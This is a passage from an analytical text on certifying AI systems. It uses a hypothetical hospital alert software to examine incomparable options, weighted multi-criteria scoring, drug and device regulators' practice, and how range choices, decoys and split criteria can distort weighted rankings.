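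The objection works for some vague terms in certification. If an alert arrives a minute late, the panel can simply decide whether it counts as missed. Dorr and colleagues reply that Chang's description doesn't fit every vague term. The line between good careers and others is vague, but people don't regard drawing it as any more arbitrary than ranking two careers. The panel's limit of 8 missed emergencies is similar. No sharp boundary separates acceptable from unacceptable rates, yet a hospital would be appalled to learn that the panel chose between 8 and 9 by tossing a coin. Chang allows that there might be a kind of vagueness that always leaves room for argument, and says its defenders would have to explain it.

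Broome's account implies that the assessor should sharpen the definition of "acceptable" until it ranks the versions. This is good advice about late alerts, but for the main question it again requires the exchange rate that the members would have to defend. Broome himself stresses that a zone of vagueness can be wide and important.

### Imprecise equality

Derek Parfit imagines judges comparing two poets and a novelist for a literary prize. The judges put neither the Novelist nor the First Poet ahead, but they rank the Second Poet slightly above the First. They need not then rank the Second Poet above the Novelist. Parfit attributes this to the inherent roughness of comparisons between such different writers. James Griffin wrote of "rough equality", though Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, suspects that Griffin meant a kind of indeterminacy.

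The main argument for this account is that many differences in value have a size but no exact size. Chang agrees with Parfit on this. Achieving a lifelong goal does far more for a person's life than a gourmet meal, but it would be odd to say that it does 6.4 times as much. If differences in value are often inexact, equality may be inexact too. Options that are "roughly equal" in this sense can still differ greatly, and the choice between them can be important. A and C differ by 30 missed emergencies per 10,000 patients, which matters a great deal.

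Chang objects that imprecise equality is not a form of equality. Equal things can replace each other in any comparison, but the First Poet can't replace the Novelist, since the Second Poet is better than the First Poet but not better than the Novelist. So Chang thinks Parfit should count imprecise equality as a fourth relation, parity. This seems correct, but it matters more to a theory of value than to a certifier. On either view, the assessor should report that the evidence supports no finer judgment and stop looking for one, because measuring the miss rate more precisely won't help if the comparison itself is rough.

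### Permissible preferences

Wlodek Rabinowicz explains value through the attitudes that people should have. On his analysis, one thing is better than another if reason requires everyone to prefer it. Two things are equally good if reason requires indifference, and on a par if a person may prefer either one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the possible combinations of required and permitted attitudes allow 15 relations between two things.

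This account makes parity much less mysterious. The ward nurse may prefer A and the data protection officer may prefer C without either being mistaken. The account also gives the expected result in the small-improvement argument. Everyone must prefer A+ to A, since A+ catches more emergencies and is no worse in any other respect, but the officer may still prefer C to both.

Dorr and colleagues raise a technical objection to Rabinowicz's analysis, on which one thing is at least as good as another if reason requires people either to prefer it or to be indifferent. Suppose two versions of a system differ only in the colour of a warning light, and reason permits people to prefer the first slightly or to be indifferent, but not to prefer the second. The first is then at least as good as the second, but not vice versa, which in ordinary usage makes the first better. On Rabinowicz's analysis it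 is not better, because reason does not require anyone to prefer it. He seems willing to accept this result, but Dorr and colleagues are not.

An assessor who follows Rabinowicz should accept that one panel could favour A and another C, and that both could be right. The account doesn't settle which preferences are reasonable, so each panel would still have to exclude unreasonable ones, such as a preference for A held by someone who gives privacy no weight.

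### The case that everything is comparable

Dorr and colleagues deny that incomparability ever occurs. They begin with ordinary language, in which people infer from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" that Kyle's is better. This inference would fail if the papers could be incomparable, yet it seems valid. So do similar inferences with "beautiful", "interesting" or any other such adjective.

Their other main argument matters more to a certifier because it concerns lines between good and not good. If one career is good and another is not, the first is better. The same should hold for "acceptable". Suppose A is just acceptable, and A−, a version that misses 4.1 emergencies, falls just short. Suppose C is incomparable with both. If C is acceptable, it must be better than A−. If it isn't, A must be better than C. In both cases C is comparable with one of them, which contradicts the assumption.

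So no version can be incomparable with versions on both sides of the line. A defender of incomparability might accept this and say that only versions on the same side can be incomparable. Dorr and colleagues find this restriction arbitrary, since the trade-offs between safety and privacy are no easier at the line than elsewhere. Each further grade, such as "very good", would add another line across which versions could not be incomparable.

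This argument applies to the panel's decision if "acceptable" means a single quality that comes in degrees. But passing the minimum levels means being safe enough, fair enough, private enough and clear enough, and Dorr and colleagues set such combinations aside. In their example, a reader learns more from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* but has more fun with *The Lord of the Rings*, so neither book matches the other on both counts. Version D fails on privacy and E passes every level, but this doesn't prove that E is better than D overall.

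Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reject the reasoning from good and not good. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* raises a related difficulty, arguing that an option with one positive and one negative feature may be neither positive nor negative overall, nor even fairly neutral. Such a system would be hard to classify as either acceptable or unacceptable.

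If everything is comparable, the small-improvement argument must go wrong somewhere. Dorr and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is that people may say "not" when they mean "not definitely". For example, people who say a balding man is "not bald, but not not bald either" mean only that he is not definitely one or the other. A panel that says neither version is better may likewise mean that neither is definitely better, in which case the versions could still be ranked.

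Their other explanation is that the standard of comparison shifts. The chair of a hiring committee may say that two candidates have equally good CVs. It would be pedantic to object that one more term of teaching would have put one of them ahead, because the chair was using a coarse standard. By a coarse standard, A and C may be equal, and so are A and A+. A+ is better than A only by a finer standard, and by that standard A and C need not be equal.

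A difficulty with the view is that it requires a single correct way to weigh safety against privacy, even if vagueness prevents anyone from identifying it. Dorr and colleagues reply that this is no stranger than a single cent making the difference between a good career and one that isn't good, which the logic they accept also implies. That reply will not reassure people who find the claim about the cent incredible.

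For an assessor, the view supports sharpening the definition, as Broome's does, or openly choosing a coarse standard. The panel could report that A and C deserve the same grade, but it should not report that no ranking exists.

### A test for the panel

The panel can distinguish the four possibilities without first deciding which philosopher is right. It should answer these questions in order, because the later ones make no sense until the members agree on what they are comparing.

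1. **Would a definition settle the matter?** Each member writes down the purpose, the patients and the considerations that count. If the disagreement disappears once they adopt one list, the criterion was vague. They should record the definition and apply it to every product.
2. **Would exact figures settle it?** In a test on 10,000 patients, A's true miss rate could be as high as 5.4 per 1,000 and C's as low as 5.5. With rates that close, C's other advantages would probably decide the matter, so a larger test could change the verdict. The members should also imagine that perfect figures arrive and match the present estimates. If they would then know which version is better, they lack evidence and should collect it.
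3. **Would a slight improvement settle it?** The members imagine A with 3.9 misses, or 3.5 if 3.9 is too close to judge, and then a similar improvement to C. If either improvement would put that version ahead, A and C are tied or nearly so, and a minor advantage such as an easier installation is enough to choose between them.
4. **Would a coin toss be an acceptable way to settle it?** If the members would be content with one, they may have missed a tie or a harmless question of definition, and should go back over the earlier answers. If they would object that there is still something to argue about, the comparison is hard.

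In the hospital example, suppose the members agree on the list, a ward trial finds that staff respond equally well to both versions, and the figures hold up in a larger test. If neither improvement puts its version ahead and nobody would accept a coin toss, then A and C are a hard comparison.

The test can't show why the comparison is hard. Incomparability, parity, imprecise equality and permissible preferences would all lead the members to give the same answers. So would a true ranking that nobody can discover, because people who don't know the ranking would also find that small improvements don't decide the comparison. The coin question identifies only vagueness that people can settle by convention, and the vagueness Dorr and colleagues have in mind would still look like a hard comparison.

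This matters if a second panel studies the same evidence and prefers C where the first preferred A. Rabinowicz's account allows both panels to be right, while Regan's implies that at least one is mistaken. Neither panel could use the test to show that the other was wrong.

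## Scoring and weighting the requirements

A panel that finds versions A and C hard to compare can still ask its members how much each difference between the versions matters, turn the answers into numbers and add them up. This is additive multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), the standard form of MCDA. It can rank every version because it puts the requirements on a common scale, which they otherwise lack. The panel can therefore justify the ranking only as well as it can justify that scale.

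### From measurements to a total

The Government Analysis Function (2024), in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, describes the method for British civil servants. For the hospital's software, the panel would take these steps:

1. Choose the criteria. The panel already has four. The guide keeps cost out of the criteria, so the panel would compare the purchase price with the total at the end.
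2. Fix a range for each criterion. Here each range runs from the worst to the best of the five versions: from 8 missed emergencies per 1,000 patients to 4, from a gap of 8 points to 2, from an attacker's gain of 9 points to 1, and from 45% of alerts explained to 85%.
3. Turn each result into a value between 0 (the worst end of the range) and 1 (the best end).
4. Ask the members for weights, and scale these to add up to 1.
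5. Multiply each value by its weight and add up the results.
6. Vary the weights to see whether the ranking changes.

The total for a version is:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄

Each v is the version's value on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. Version A's attacker's gain of 6 points is 3 points better than the worst result, on a range of 8 points, so its privacy value is 3/8, or 0.375. Suppose the members choose weights of 0.48 for safety, 0.20 for fairness, and 0.16 each for privacy and transparency:

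| Version | Safety (0.48) | Fairness (0.20) | Privacy (0.16) | Transparency (0.16) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.53 |
| D | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.58 |
| E | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.34 |

A's total is 0.48 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.375 + 0.16 × 0 = 0.64, the highest of the five. D comes second even though it fails the panel's privacy limit, because its narrow gap between groups and its low miss rate compensate for the leak. A panel that doesn't want to allow such compensation should apply its minimum levels before adding up the scores, which leaves A ahead of C.

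These values assume that every step along a range matters equally. That is reasonable for missed emergencies, since each one puts a patient in danger, but less obvious for privacy. The Government Analysis Function recommends asking for midpoints, so the members name the attacker's gain whose value to them is halfway between those of 9 points and 1. If they answer 6, they think cutting the gain from 9 to 6 matters as much as cutting it from 6 to 1. A's privacy value then rises to 0.5 and its total to 0.66.

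For the last step, the panel might lower the weight on safety while keeping the other three in proportion to one another. A stays ahead of C until the safety weight falls to about 0.39, so a member who would give safety 0.35 should prefer C. Rankings can be much more sensitive to the weights than this. In a worked example from the UK government's guidance on options appraisal, raising the largest weight from 50% to 60%, at the expense of two others, swaps the top two options.

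### When the panel may add

Adding the scores is valid only if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that the rate at which certifiers would trade one criterion for another does not depend on the level of any third.

The hospital's criteria might fail this test. Suppose the facilitator asks how many extra missed emergencies the members would accept for clearer alerts, and one replies that it depends on the gap between patient groups. If the software serves one group badly, clinicians who understand its alerts may notice what it overlooks and watch those patients themselves. Clear alerts would then be worth more with a gap of 8 points than with a gap of 2, so no single weight for transparency would suit both. The Government Analysis Function treats "it depends" as a warning sign and suggests revising the criteria. For example, the panel could replace missed emergencies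 with the number of patients in each group whom staff fail to reach in time, which would already include the benefit of clear alerts.

The UK government also wants criteria to have no causal influence on each other. The hospital's four criteria would fail that requirement, because correcting the bias in version D probably made it leak more. But the formula doesn't need criteria to be causally independent. *Advancing structured decision-making in drug regulation at the FDA and EMA* (Angelis and Phillips, 2020) describes a model in which the facilitator checked for independent preferences even where two effects of a drug had a common cause. Similarly, a correction can affect both fairness and privacy without changing how much of one the members would trade for the other.

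### Asking for swing weights

A swing weight is the value of moving from the worst to the best end of a particular range on a criterion. Inexperienced analysts often ask people how important each criterion is instead, a practice the UK government's guidance rejects. In the guidance's example, a family choosing a car might rate safety as very important, but if every car on their list is about equally safe, safety should have little influence on which one they buy.

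To elicit swing weights, the facilitator asks the members to imagine a version of the system at the worst end of every range. It misses 8 emergencies per 1,000 patients, and clinicians can explain only 45% of its alerts. Its fairness gap is 8 points and the attacker's gain is 9. The members may move one criterion to its best end. Suppose they choose safety, which halves the missed emergencies. The facilitator gives that swing 100 points, then asks which criterion they would move next and how much that swing is worth compared with the first. They give fairness 42 points, and privacy and transparency 33 each. Dividing each figure by the total of 208 gives the weights in the table.

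The members can then check what they have agreed to. A weight of 0.48 spread over 4 missed emergencies makes each one worth 0.12, while a weight of 0.16 spread over 8 points of attacker's gain makes each point worth 0.02. One missed emergency per 1,000 patients is therefore worth:

- 6 points of attacker's gain,
- 3.6 points of the gap between groups, or
- 30 points of alerts explained.

The facilitator might ask whether the members would accept one more missed emergency per 1,000 to cut the attacker's gain from 8 points to 2. If they would refuse, they have given privacy too much weight relative to safety, and if they would accept gladly, too little.

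### The analytic hierarchy process

A popular alternative, the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), builds its weights from comparisons of two criteria at a time. Linkov, Satterstrom and colleagues (2006), who studied the clean-up of polluted sediment, give a typical question in *Multicriteria Decision Analysis*: which is more important, public acceptability or cost? People answer on a numerical scale. The method assumes that people are better at relative judgments than absolute ones.

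With four criteria, the panel compares six pairs. Suppose it judges safety to be twice as important as fairness and three times as important as privacy or transparency. It also judges fairness to be twice as important as privacy or transparency, and those two to be equally important. These judgments are slightly inconsistent, because if safety is twice as important as fairness, and fairness twice as important as privacy, then safety should be four times as important as privacy, not three. AHP calculates the weights that fit the judgments best, here about 0.46 for safety, 0.26 for fairness, and 0.14 each for privacy and transparency. It also scores the versions from pairwise comparisons, such as how much better C is than A on privacy.

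The weights look similar to the swing weights but measure something different. In its usual form, AHP has the panel judge the importance of safety as such, without considering that the versions range from 8 missed emergencies to 4. The panel would give the same answers if they ranged from 4.1 to 4, which is the mistake in the car example. The Government Analysis Function adds that tolerating inconsistent answers can have unpredictable consequences, and Linkov and colleagues note that AHP sometimes produces circular rankings. A panel that likes paired questions can still use them to compare swings.

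### The price implied by a choice

Some members may object to any rate of exchange between privacy and missed emergencies, and prefer to judge each version as a whole. The main argument for weighting is that an overall judgment still weighs privacy against missed emergencies. Linkov and colleagues observe that informal decisions often rest on "implicit weights", which nobody else can inspect.

If the panel picks A over C, it accepts a gap 1 point wider, an attacker's gain 3 points higher and a share of alerts explained 40 points lower, in exchange for catching 3 more emergencies per 1,000 patients. That choice implies that the three losses together are no worse than missing 3 emergencies per 1,000, so no single loss is worse than that either. Picking C would imply that the three losses together are at least that bad. Since either choice sets a limit on how much the losses matter, the panel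 may as well state that limit openly so that patients and developers can challenge it.

If the panel doesn't state the rate at which it trades missed emergencies for privacy, that rate can also vary between cases, which leads to worse decisions. For example, the panel might prefer a private version of one product that misses 1 more emergency per 1,000 patients and lowers the attacker's gain by 2 points, then reject a private version of another product that also misses 1 more but lowers the gain by 8. If both products monitor the same number of patients, reversing both decisions would leave the number of missed emergencies unchanged and lower the attacker's gain by 8 points instead of 2. Members would have noticed this inconsistency if they had written down a rate.

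Angelis and Phillips add a psychological argument that people can hold only about five to nine pieces of information in mind at once, and that simple formulas usually predict how patients will fare better than clinicians do. In a 1996 analysis of 136 comparisons, only about 5% favoured the clinicians. This is good evidence that people combine information badly, and so a reason to let a computer do the adding, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular weights. Researchers could check the clinicians' predictions against what happened to the patients, but they cannot check the weight given to privacy against any later event.

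### What a choice leaves open

The argument that choices imply trade-off rates establishes at most a range of weights. If the other three weights stay in proportion, any safety weight above 0.39 puts A ahead of C, so a panel that has picked A has no reason yet to set the safety weight at 0.48 rather than 0.7. Further choices would narrow the range. For example, if the members would pick C over a version of A that missed 5 emergencies, the safety weight must be below about 0.49. But they may find some of these choices as hard as the original one. And if A and C are on a par, members can pick A without believing that its advantages outweigh C's.

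The argument from the two products still holds despite this objection, because the panel wasted privacy whatever its members believed about parity. But any fixed rate would have prevented the waste. At 1 point of attacker's gain per missed emergency, the panel would have accepted both private versions, and at 20 points it would have rejected both. The argument is therefore a strong reason to apply one rate to similar products, but it doesn't help the panel choose the rate.

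The weights may also not exist until someone asks for them. The Government Analysis Function warns that people's direct ratings of how strongly they prefer something are not very repeatable, although their rankings are. Angelis and Phillips report that experts usually revised their first weights after a facilitator's checks, and consider it a benefit that modelling helps people "construct their value preferences". If people construct their preferences this way, a different facilitator or question order might have led the hospital's panel to 0.40 instead of 0.48, and A's lead over C would almost disappear.

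The weights can still be useful. People often form a view by working through its consequences, and a member who, after several checks, still accepts 6 points of attacker's gain per missed emergency has a position that others can question. But the panel has then chosen the rate, so it should give reasons for it rather than present 0.48 as a measurement.

### What drug and device regulators adopted

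Drug regulators have tried these methods more thoroughly than anyone certifying AI, since every approval weighs benefits against side effects. The European Medicines Agency tested MCDA on five drugs then under review. According to the agency's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 4 report* (2012), teams of four to six assessors each completed a model in less than a working day, separately from the official assessment. They rated modelling above their usual process on all 20 items of a questionnaire. This suggests that the method is practical and that assessors like it, but not that it leads to better decisions.

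Angelis and Phillips describe a case from 2011 in more detail. European regulators agreed that belimumab, a new drug for lupus, had modest benefits, but disagreed about its safety. Five experts spent a day comparing two doses with a placebo on nine criteria, using swing weights. Their totals, out of 100, were very close until they removed one criterion:

| Criteria included | 10 mg dose | 1 mg dose | Placebo |
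|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 38 | 42 | 40 |
| All except potential serious adverse events | 46 | 33 | 33 |

The experts had given potential serious adverse events, such as tumours, a weight of 16%. The trials had recorded no such events, so the experts tried a weight of zero, and the 10 mg dose clearly scored highest. Three months later the EMA's drug committee, which had not seen the model, gave the drug a favourable opinion.

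Angelis and Phillips, one of whom ran the session, say the model helped resolve the disagreement. It did identify the source of the disagreement, by showing that the result depended on how seriously to take a harm that nobody had yet observed, but calculation could not determine how seriously to take it. The absence of such events in the trials suggests that they are rare, which is a reason to lower their estimated probability. It is no reason to think they would matter less if they occurred, as a weight of zero implies.

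The EMA adopted only part of the method. The 2012 report, which gives its authors' views and not the committee's, suggested full models for difficult or contentious cases, but the pilot that followed used only an "effects table", which lists each important benefit and harm with its measurements and uncertainties. The assessors do the weighing themselves. The agency has requested an effects table for new active substances since 2015. It accepts weighted models from companies but doesn't require them. Angelis and Phillips find it hard to tell whether such models have influenced any decision, partly because the committee's meetings are closed, and they suspect that regulators are sensitive about disclosing their value judgments.

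The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been more explicit about declining to score and weight benefits and risks. Its *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes a "structured, qualitative approach", in which reviewers set out the evidence, uncertainties and conclusions on the disease, existing treatments, benefits and risks. A company may submit an analysis that combines benefits and risks, which can inform but not determine the decision. In slides explaining the choice, the FDA calls the assessment "a qualitative exercise grounded in the quantification of various data".

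The FDA has gone further and used patients' trade-offs in its decisions on medical devices. Its *Patient Preference Information (PPI) in Medical Device Decision Making* describes a company's study which found that some patients would accept the risks of doing dialysis at home alone. The study informed the agency's decision to approve the company's dialysis machine for wider use. In March 2026 the agency announced updated guidance on collecting such evidence (FDA, 2026). The hospital's panel could ask patients how many more missed emergencies they would accept for better privacy. Their answers might be as unstable as the panel's, but they would come from the people who bear both risks.

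Both agencies have adopted an orderly way of presenting evidence, but neither requires a weighted total. A certifier who relies on one therefore can't cite drug approval as a precedent. The agencies' caution doesn't prove that weighted totals are unsound, since an agency may also be reluctant to publish weights because critics could attack them.

### Trust scores for AI

Scoring AI systems for trustworthiness has commercial appeal. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that buyers can't tell careful developers from those who merely claim to be careful, so the market doesn't reward the extra effort. In a survey they cite of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. They propose independent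 certification that would make trustworthiness "measurable, comparable, and commercially rewarded".

They also worry that developers will do no more than the minimum standards require. The hospital example supports this worry, because a simple pass would give the developer no credit for offering C instead of the dominated version E. A score would give that credit, but the proposal is mainly about the institution that would do the measuring and does not settle how much each requirement should count. The measurements are not ready either, since McCormack and Bendechache found significant barriers to standardising the criteria.

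A further difficulty with a general trust score is that swing weights apply only to particular ranges and a particular use, so the weights for a hospital's warning system would be wrong for software that sorts job applications. Neither CEN-CENELEC's draft standard nor the Fraunhofer catalog sets common thresholds, because uses differ so much, and common weights would be even harder to defend. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to judge what happens to people after a system is in use, which for the hospital means counting patients reached in time as well as alerts. Certifiers could publish the result on each requirement so that systems can be compared without a total score. A hospital could then see that clinicians understand C's alerts far better than A's, and apply its own weights if it wanted a ranking.

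## How weights and totals mislead, and how to detect it

The winner of a weighted total can change even though nobody has changed their mind about safety, fairness, privacy or transparency. This usually happens because the panel has misused the method, for example by keeping its weights while changing the scales, counting one quality twice, or adding up grades as if they were measurements. Even when the panel uses the method correctly, a large enough gain on one criterion makes up for almost any loss on another, and some balanced versions of the system lose under every possible set of weights. The panel could combine rankings instead of scores, but Arrow's theorem, a result from voting theory, limits how well that can work.

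### Keeping the weights while changing the range

The panel chose its weights (0.48 for safety, 0.20 for fairness, and 0.16 each for privacy and transparency) by judging particular ranges, such as the move from 8 missed emergencies to 4. Those ranges depend on which five versions the developer submitted. Suppose another assessor objects to this and keeps the weights but substitutes fixed ranges: 0 to 40 missed emergencies per 1,000 patients, a gap of 0 to 20 points, an attacker's gain of 0 to 50 points, and 0 to 100% of alerts explained.

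| Version | Total on the original ranges | Total on the fixed ranges |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| D | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| E | 0.34 | 0.81 |

A drops from first place to fourth, behind even E, which is worse than C on every criterion. If the other weights keep their proportions, A now beats C only when safety has a weight above about 0.68, compared with 0.39 on the original ranges.

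Steele and colleagues warn of this effect in *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (2008). They point out that when the weights stay the same, the ranking depends on the scales that analysts use for scoring. The reason is that a weight covers a whole range, so each unit is worth less when the range is wider. A missed emergency was worth 0.12 and is now worth 0.48/40, or 0.012. The other units have shrunk too, but by different factors, so the exchange rates have moved:

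| One missed emergency per 1,000 patients is worth | Original ranges | Fixed ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's gain | 6 points | 3.75 points |
| Gap between groups | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |
| Alerts explained | 30 points | 7.5 points |

The assessor has made a missed emergency count for only a quarter as many clear alerts as before, probably without noticing. Anyone checking a scoring model can find this error by comparing the exchange rates between criteria before and after a change of scale. If the rates differ and nobody has given a reason, the weights are wrong.

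To correct the weights, the assessor multiplies each one by the new range divided by the old one, then scales the results to add up to 1. The weights become about 0.70, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.06, and A leads C again. This restores the panel's original exchange rates but doesn't test whether they were sound. The correction works only if equal steps anywhere along a range matter equally. If the panel valued the first steps more than the later ones, the assessor has to ask its members for new weights.

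### Rejected versions that change the winner

A related fault is rank reversal, in which adding or removing one option changes the order of two others. The panel has good reasons to discard B and D, which fail its minimum levels, and E, which C dominates. Suppose it then resets the ranges to fit the versions that remain, and again keeps the weights:

| Versions that set the ranges | Total for A | Total for C |
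|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| A, C and E | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| A and C | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| A, C and a decoy | 0.71 | 0.52 |

Removing B and D puts C ahead of A, even though neither A nor C has changed. So a panel that applies the minimum levels before adding up the scores must keep the original ranges for A to stay ahead.

The last row shows how a developer could exploit this. The decoy misses 7 emergencies, has a gap of 8 points and an attacker's gain of 9, and clinicians understand 45% of its alerts. Both A and C dominate it, so nobody would approve it. But its poor results widen the ranges for fairness and privacy, which makes C's advantages on both look smaller, so A ranks first.

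The cause is the same as before. With only A and C left, the safety weight of 0.48 covers a difference of 3 missed emergencies instead of 4, and the fairness weight of 0.20 covers 1 point instead of 6. At the panel's exchange rates, the four weights should now be about 0.59, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.26, and A would beat C by 0.59 to 0.41.

*PEJWAK* (2026) examines this mechanism by adding a decoy that is worse than every original option on all five criteria. The decoy moved the existing values closer to 1, but by different amounts on different criteria. Removing options had less predictable effects. Every removal changed at least one range, but five reversed no pair. So if an assessor leaves out one version at a time and finds no reversal, the scales may still be unsound. The assessor should also check whether the ranges came from the versions under review.

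*PEJWAK* proves that reversals of this kind cannot happen if the analyst fixes the ranges and weights independently of the options, because each version's total then depends only on its own results. But a later version may fall outside the fixed range. If the panel gives a value of zero to anything worse than 40 missed emergencies, a version that misses 80 gets the same value as one that misses 41. The panel should instead let values go below zero.

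Some textbooks teach scaling that depends on which options are compared. *Chapter 8 Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2025) divides each result by the best in the set, or divides the best by each result when lower is better. On the hospital's figures, this puts A ahead of C by 0.08 when all five versions are compared, but by only 0.01 when A and C are compared alone. The method also fails if any version misses no emergencies, because every other version then gets a safety value of zero, whether it misses one emergency or fifty.

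The analytic hierarchy process, which builds weights and scores from paired comparisons, has long had the same problem. According to *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025), Belton and Gear first showed that adding a dominated or nearly identical option could reorder the rest. Saaty and Vargas replied that some reversals are legitimate, because a new option may change the context of the decision. This argument has some merit, since C shows that clear alerts are feasible, which makes E's results harder to excuse. But removing B gives the panel no information about how A compares with C, so the argument doesn't justify a reversal in that case.

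In additive scoring, fixed ranges and matching weights prevent rank reversal, so a reversal results from misusing the method. *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023) is therefore too pessimistic about additive scoring when it states that some type of rank reversal occurs in virtually every method of this family.

### Experiments on weights and ranges

The repairs so far assume that a panel adjusts its weights when the ranges change, but experiments suggest that people adjust them too little. Von Nitzsch and Weber found this with both methods they tested in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993). Monat's *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (2009) collects results from several such studies. Some use an index that is 1 if people adjust their weights fully when a range changes and 0 if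 they don't adjust them at all. On this index, von Nitzsch and Weber's results ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. In five of six experiments by Beattie and Baron, the range made no difference to the weights.

The way of asking matters a good deal. Fischer compared three ways in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, and Monat gives the scores:

- **Direct questions about importance:** 0.12.
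- **Swing weights:** 0.62.
- **Trade-offs between criteria:** 0.63 to 0.78.

Swing weights are therefore a large improvement on asking how important safety is, but they don't remove the bias. Monat shows that an index of 0.62 can still produce a bad decision. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The cheapest of three cars costs $15,900 and the most expensive costs $16,100. If the analyst makes that $200 difference span the whole price scale, the cheapest car wins with 7 points out of 10. The most expensive car gets 3, even though it is better in every other way. With weights adjusted to an index of 0.62, the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94.

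Monat's remedy is a "global" scale. The buyer names an excellent price and a terrible one, then gives ordinary importance weights. Monat tested this on 42 students and staff, who compared three similar cars. With the global scale, everyone put the best car first, and nobody ranked the cheapest car above the middle one, which cost $100 more. With swing weights on the narrow ranges, 98% still chose the best car, but 14% preferred the cheapest to the middle one. Two-thirds of participants preferred Monat's method.

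These results are weaker evidence than they appear. Monat designed the tests around situations where narrow ranges cause problems, and counted it as an error to prefer a slightly worse car that was $100 cheaper. Participants also disagreed widely about what price was "terrible", with answers from $22,000 to $60,000, so the same importance weight implied very different values for a dollar.

A certifier would face this problem too. The assessor with the fixed ranges combined wide scales with unchanged weights. If that assessor had set the worst safety result at 10 missed emergencies instead of 40, A would have come first, and at 20, C would have come first. Fixed ranges help prevent rank reversal, but the panel still needs to judge the swings over those ranges. Better still, it can ask directly how many points of attacker's gain one missed emergency is worth, since trade-off questions did best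 in Fischer's comparison.

### Counting one quality twice

Suppose A leads C by 0.64 to 0.53, and the panel then replaces its transparency criterion with two, one for alerts on the day shift and one for alerts at night. Each version gets the same result on both. If each new criterion keeps the old weight of 0.16 and the panel scales all the weights to add up to 1, C beats A by 0.60 to 0.55, even though the panel has learned nothing new about either version.

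A careful panel would divide the 0.16 between the two shifts. But Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, found that people tend to give a requirement more weight when they see it in more detail. In AI certification, fairness is especially likely to gain weight this way because it has many more measures than transparency.

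*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes that these biases arise because people start by dividing the weight equally among the items they see, then adjust too little towards their real preferences. This explanation fitted the weights that employees of an electric utility gave for plans to expand its system.

If the explanation is right, even the grouping of the criteria could decide the hospital's case. A panel that sees four separate requirements would start with a weight of 0.25 for each, and with those weights C leads A by 0.67 to 0.47. A panel that sees "safety" beside a group called "patients' rights", containing the other three, would start with 0.50 for safety and a sixth for each of the others, and with those weights A leads C by 0.65 to 0.53.

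A similar effect occurs in choices between gambles. When Guhling and Römeis (2026) split one outcome in a table into two, the share of people choosing the option that outcome favoured rose by about 19.5 percentage points. Further splits added less, and moving the split outcomes to the right of the table weakened the effect by about 9 points. These figures may not carry over to certification criteria, which lack the stated probabilities that gambles have. Still, a panel can easily vary the order of the columns.

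An assessor can check for double counting by looking for two criteria that rank the versions in nearly the same order, then asking the panel members what weight they would give the pair as a single criterion. The panel can prevent most double counting by setting each requirement's weight before dividing that weight among its measures. The way criteria are grouped still biases the weights, so the panel should weight the criteria both singly and in groups, and discuss any large difference.

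Columns that rank the versions the same way may still measure different concerns. Missed emergencies and false alarms, for example, might produce the same ranking, but they harm different patients, so both may deserve a weight. The panel has to judge whether such columns are duplicates.

### Compensation and balanced versions

Compensation put D second on the original ranges despite its failure on privacy, and it can offset a much larger failure. Suppose the developer improved D until it missed no emergencies. Each emergency it no longer missed would add 0.12, raising its total to 1.18, which exceeds 1 because zero misses lies beyond the best end of the range. D would then beat A's 0.64 even if the attacker's gain against D rose from 9 points to 35, which means the attacker would guess right 85 times in 100.

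The panel judged the trade-off between emergencies and privacy for gains of 1 to 9 points, but never considered a gain of 35. An assessor can expose this by working out how much worse the winning version could get on each criterion before it lost, then asking the members whether they would still approve a version that bad.

Minimum levels rule out the worst cases, but a version just inside a limit can still fully offset its weakness with strengths elsewhere. The panel can also use a curved scale, so that each further point of attacker's gain lowers the total by more than the last. This makes the weakness harder to offset, but still possible.

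A less familiar limitation is that weighted totals can fail to select a version that is fairly good at everything. Suppose the developer builds F, which misses 5.6 emergencies, has a gap of 4.6 points and an attacker's gain of 4.6, and raises alerts that clinicians understand 64% of the time. No other version dominates F, and a hospital might well want a compromise between A and C. But if every step along a range counts equally, no set of weights can put F first.

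A and C average 5.5 missed emergencies, a gap of 4.5, an attacker's gain of 4.5 and 65% of alerts explained, which is better than F on every criterion. The average of their totals is therefore higher than F's total for any weights, so at least one of them must beat F.

This might be a fair reason to reject F if the hospital could install A on half its wards and C on the other half, but a panel that must certify one version for every ward doesn't have that option. If the panel replaced each value by its square root, so that improvements from the worst end counted most, F would win with 0.75, against 0.72 for A and 0.70 for C. Members would need a reason for using this curve, though, since otherwise they could choose it to suit F.

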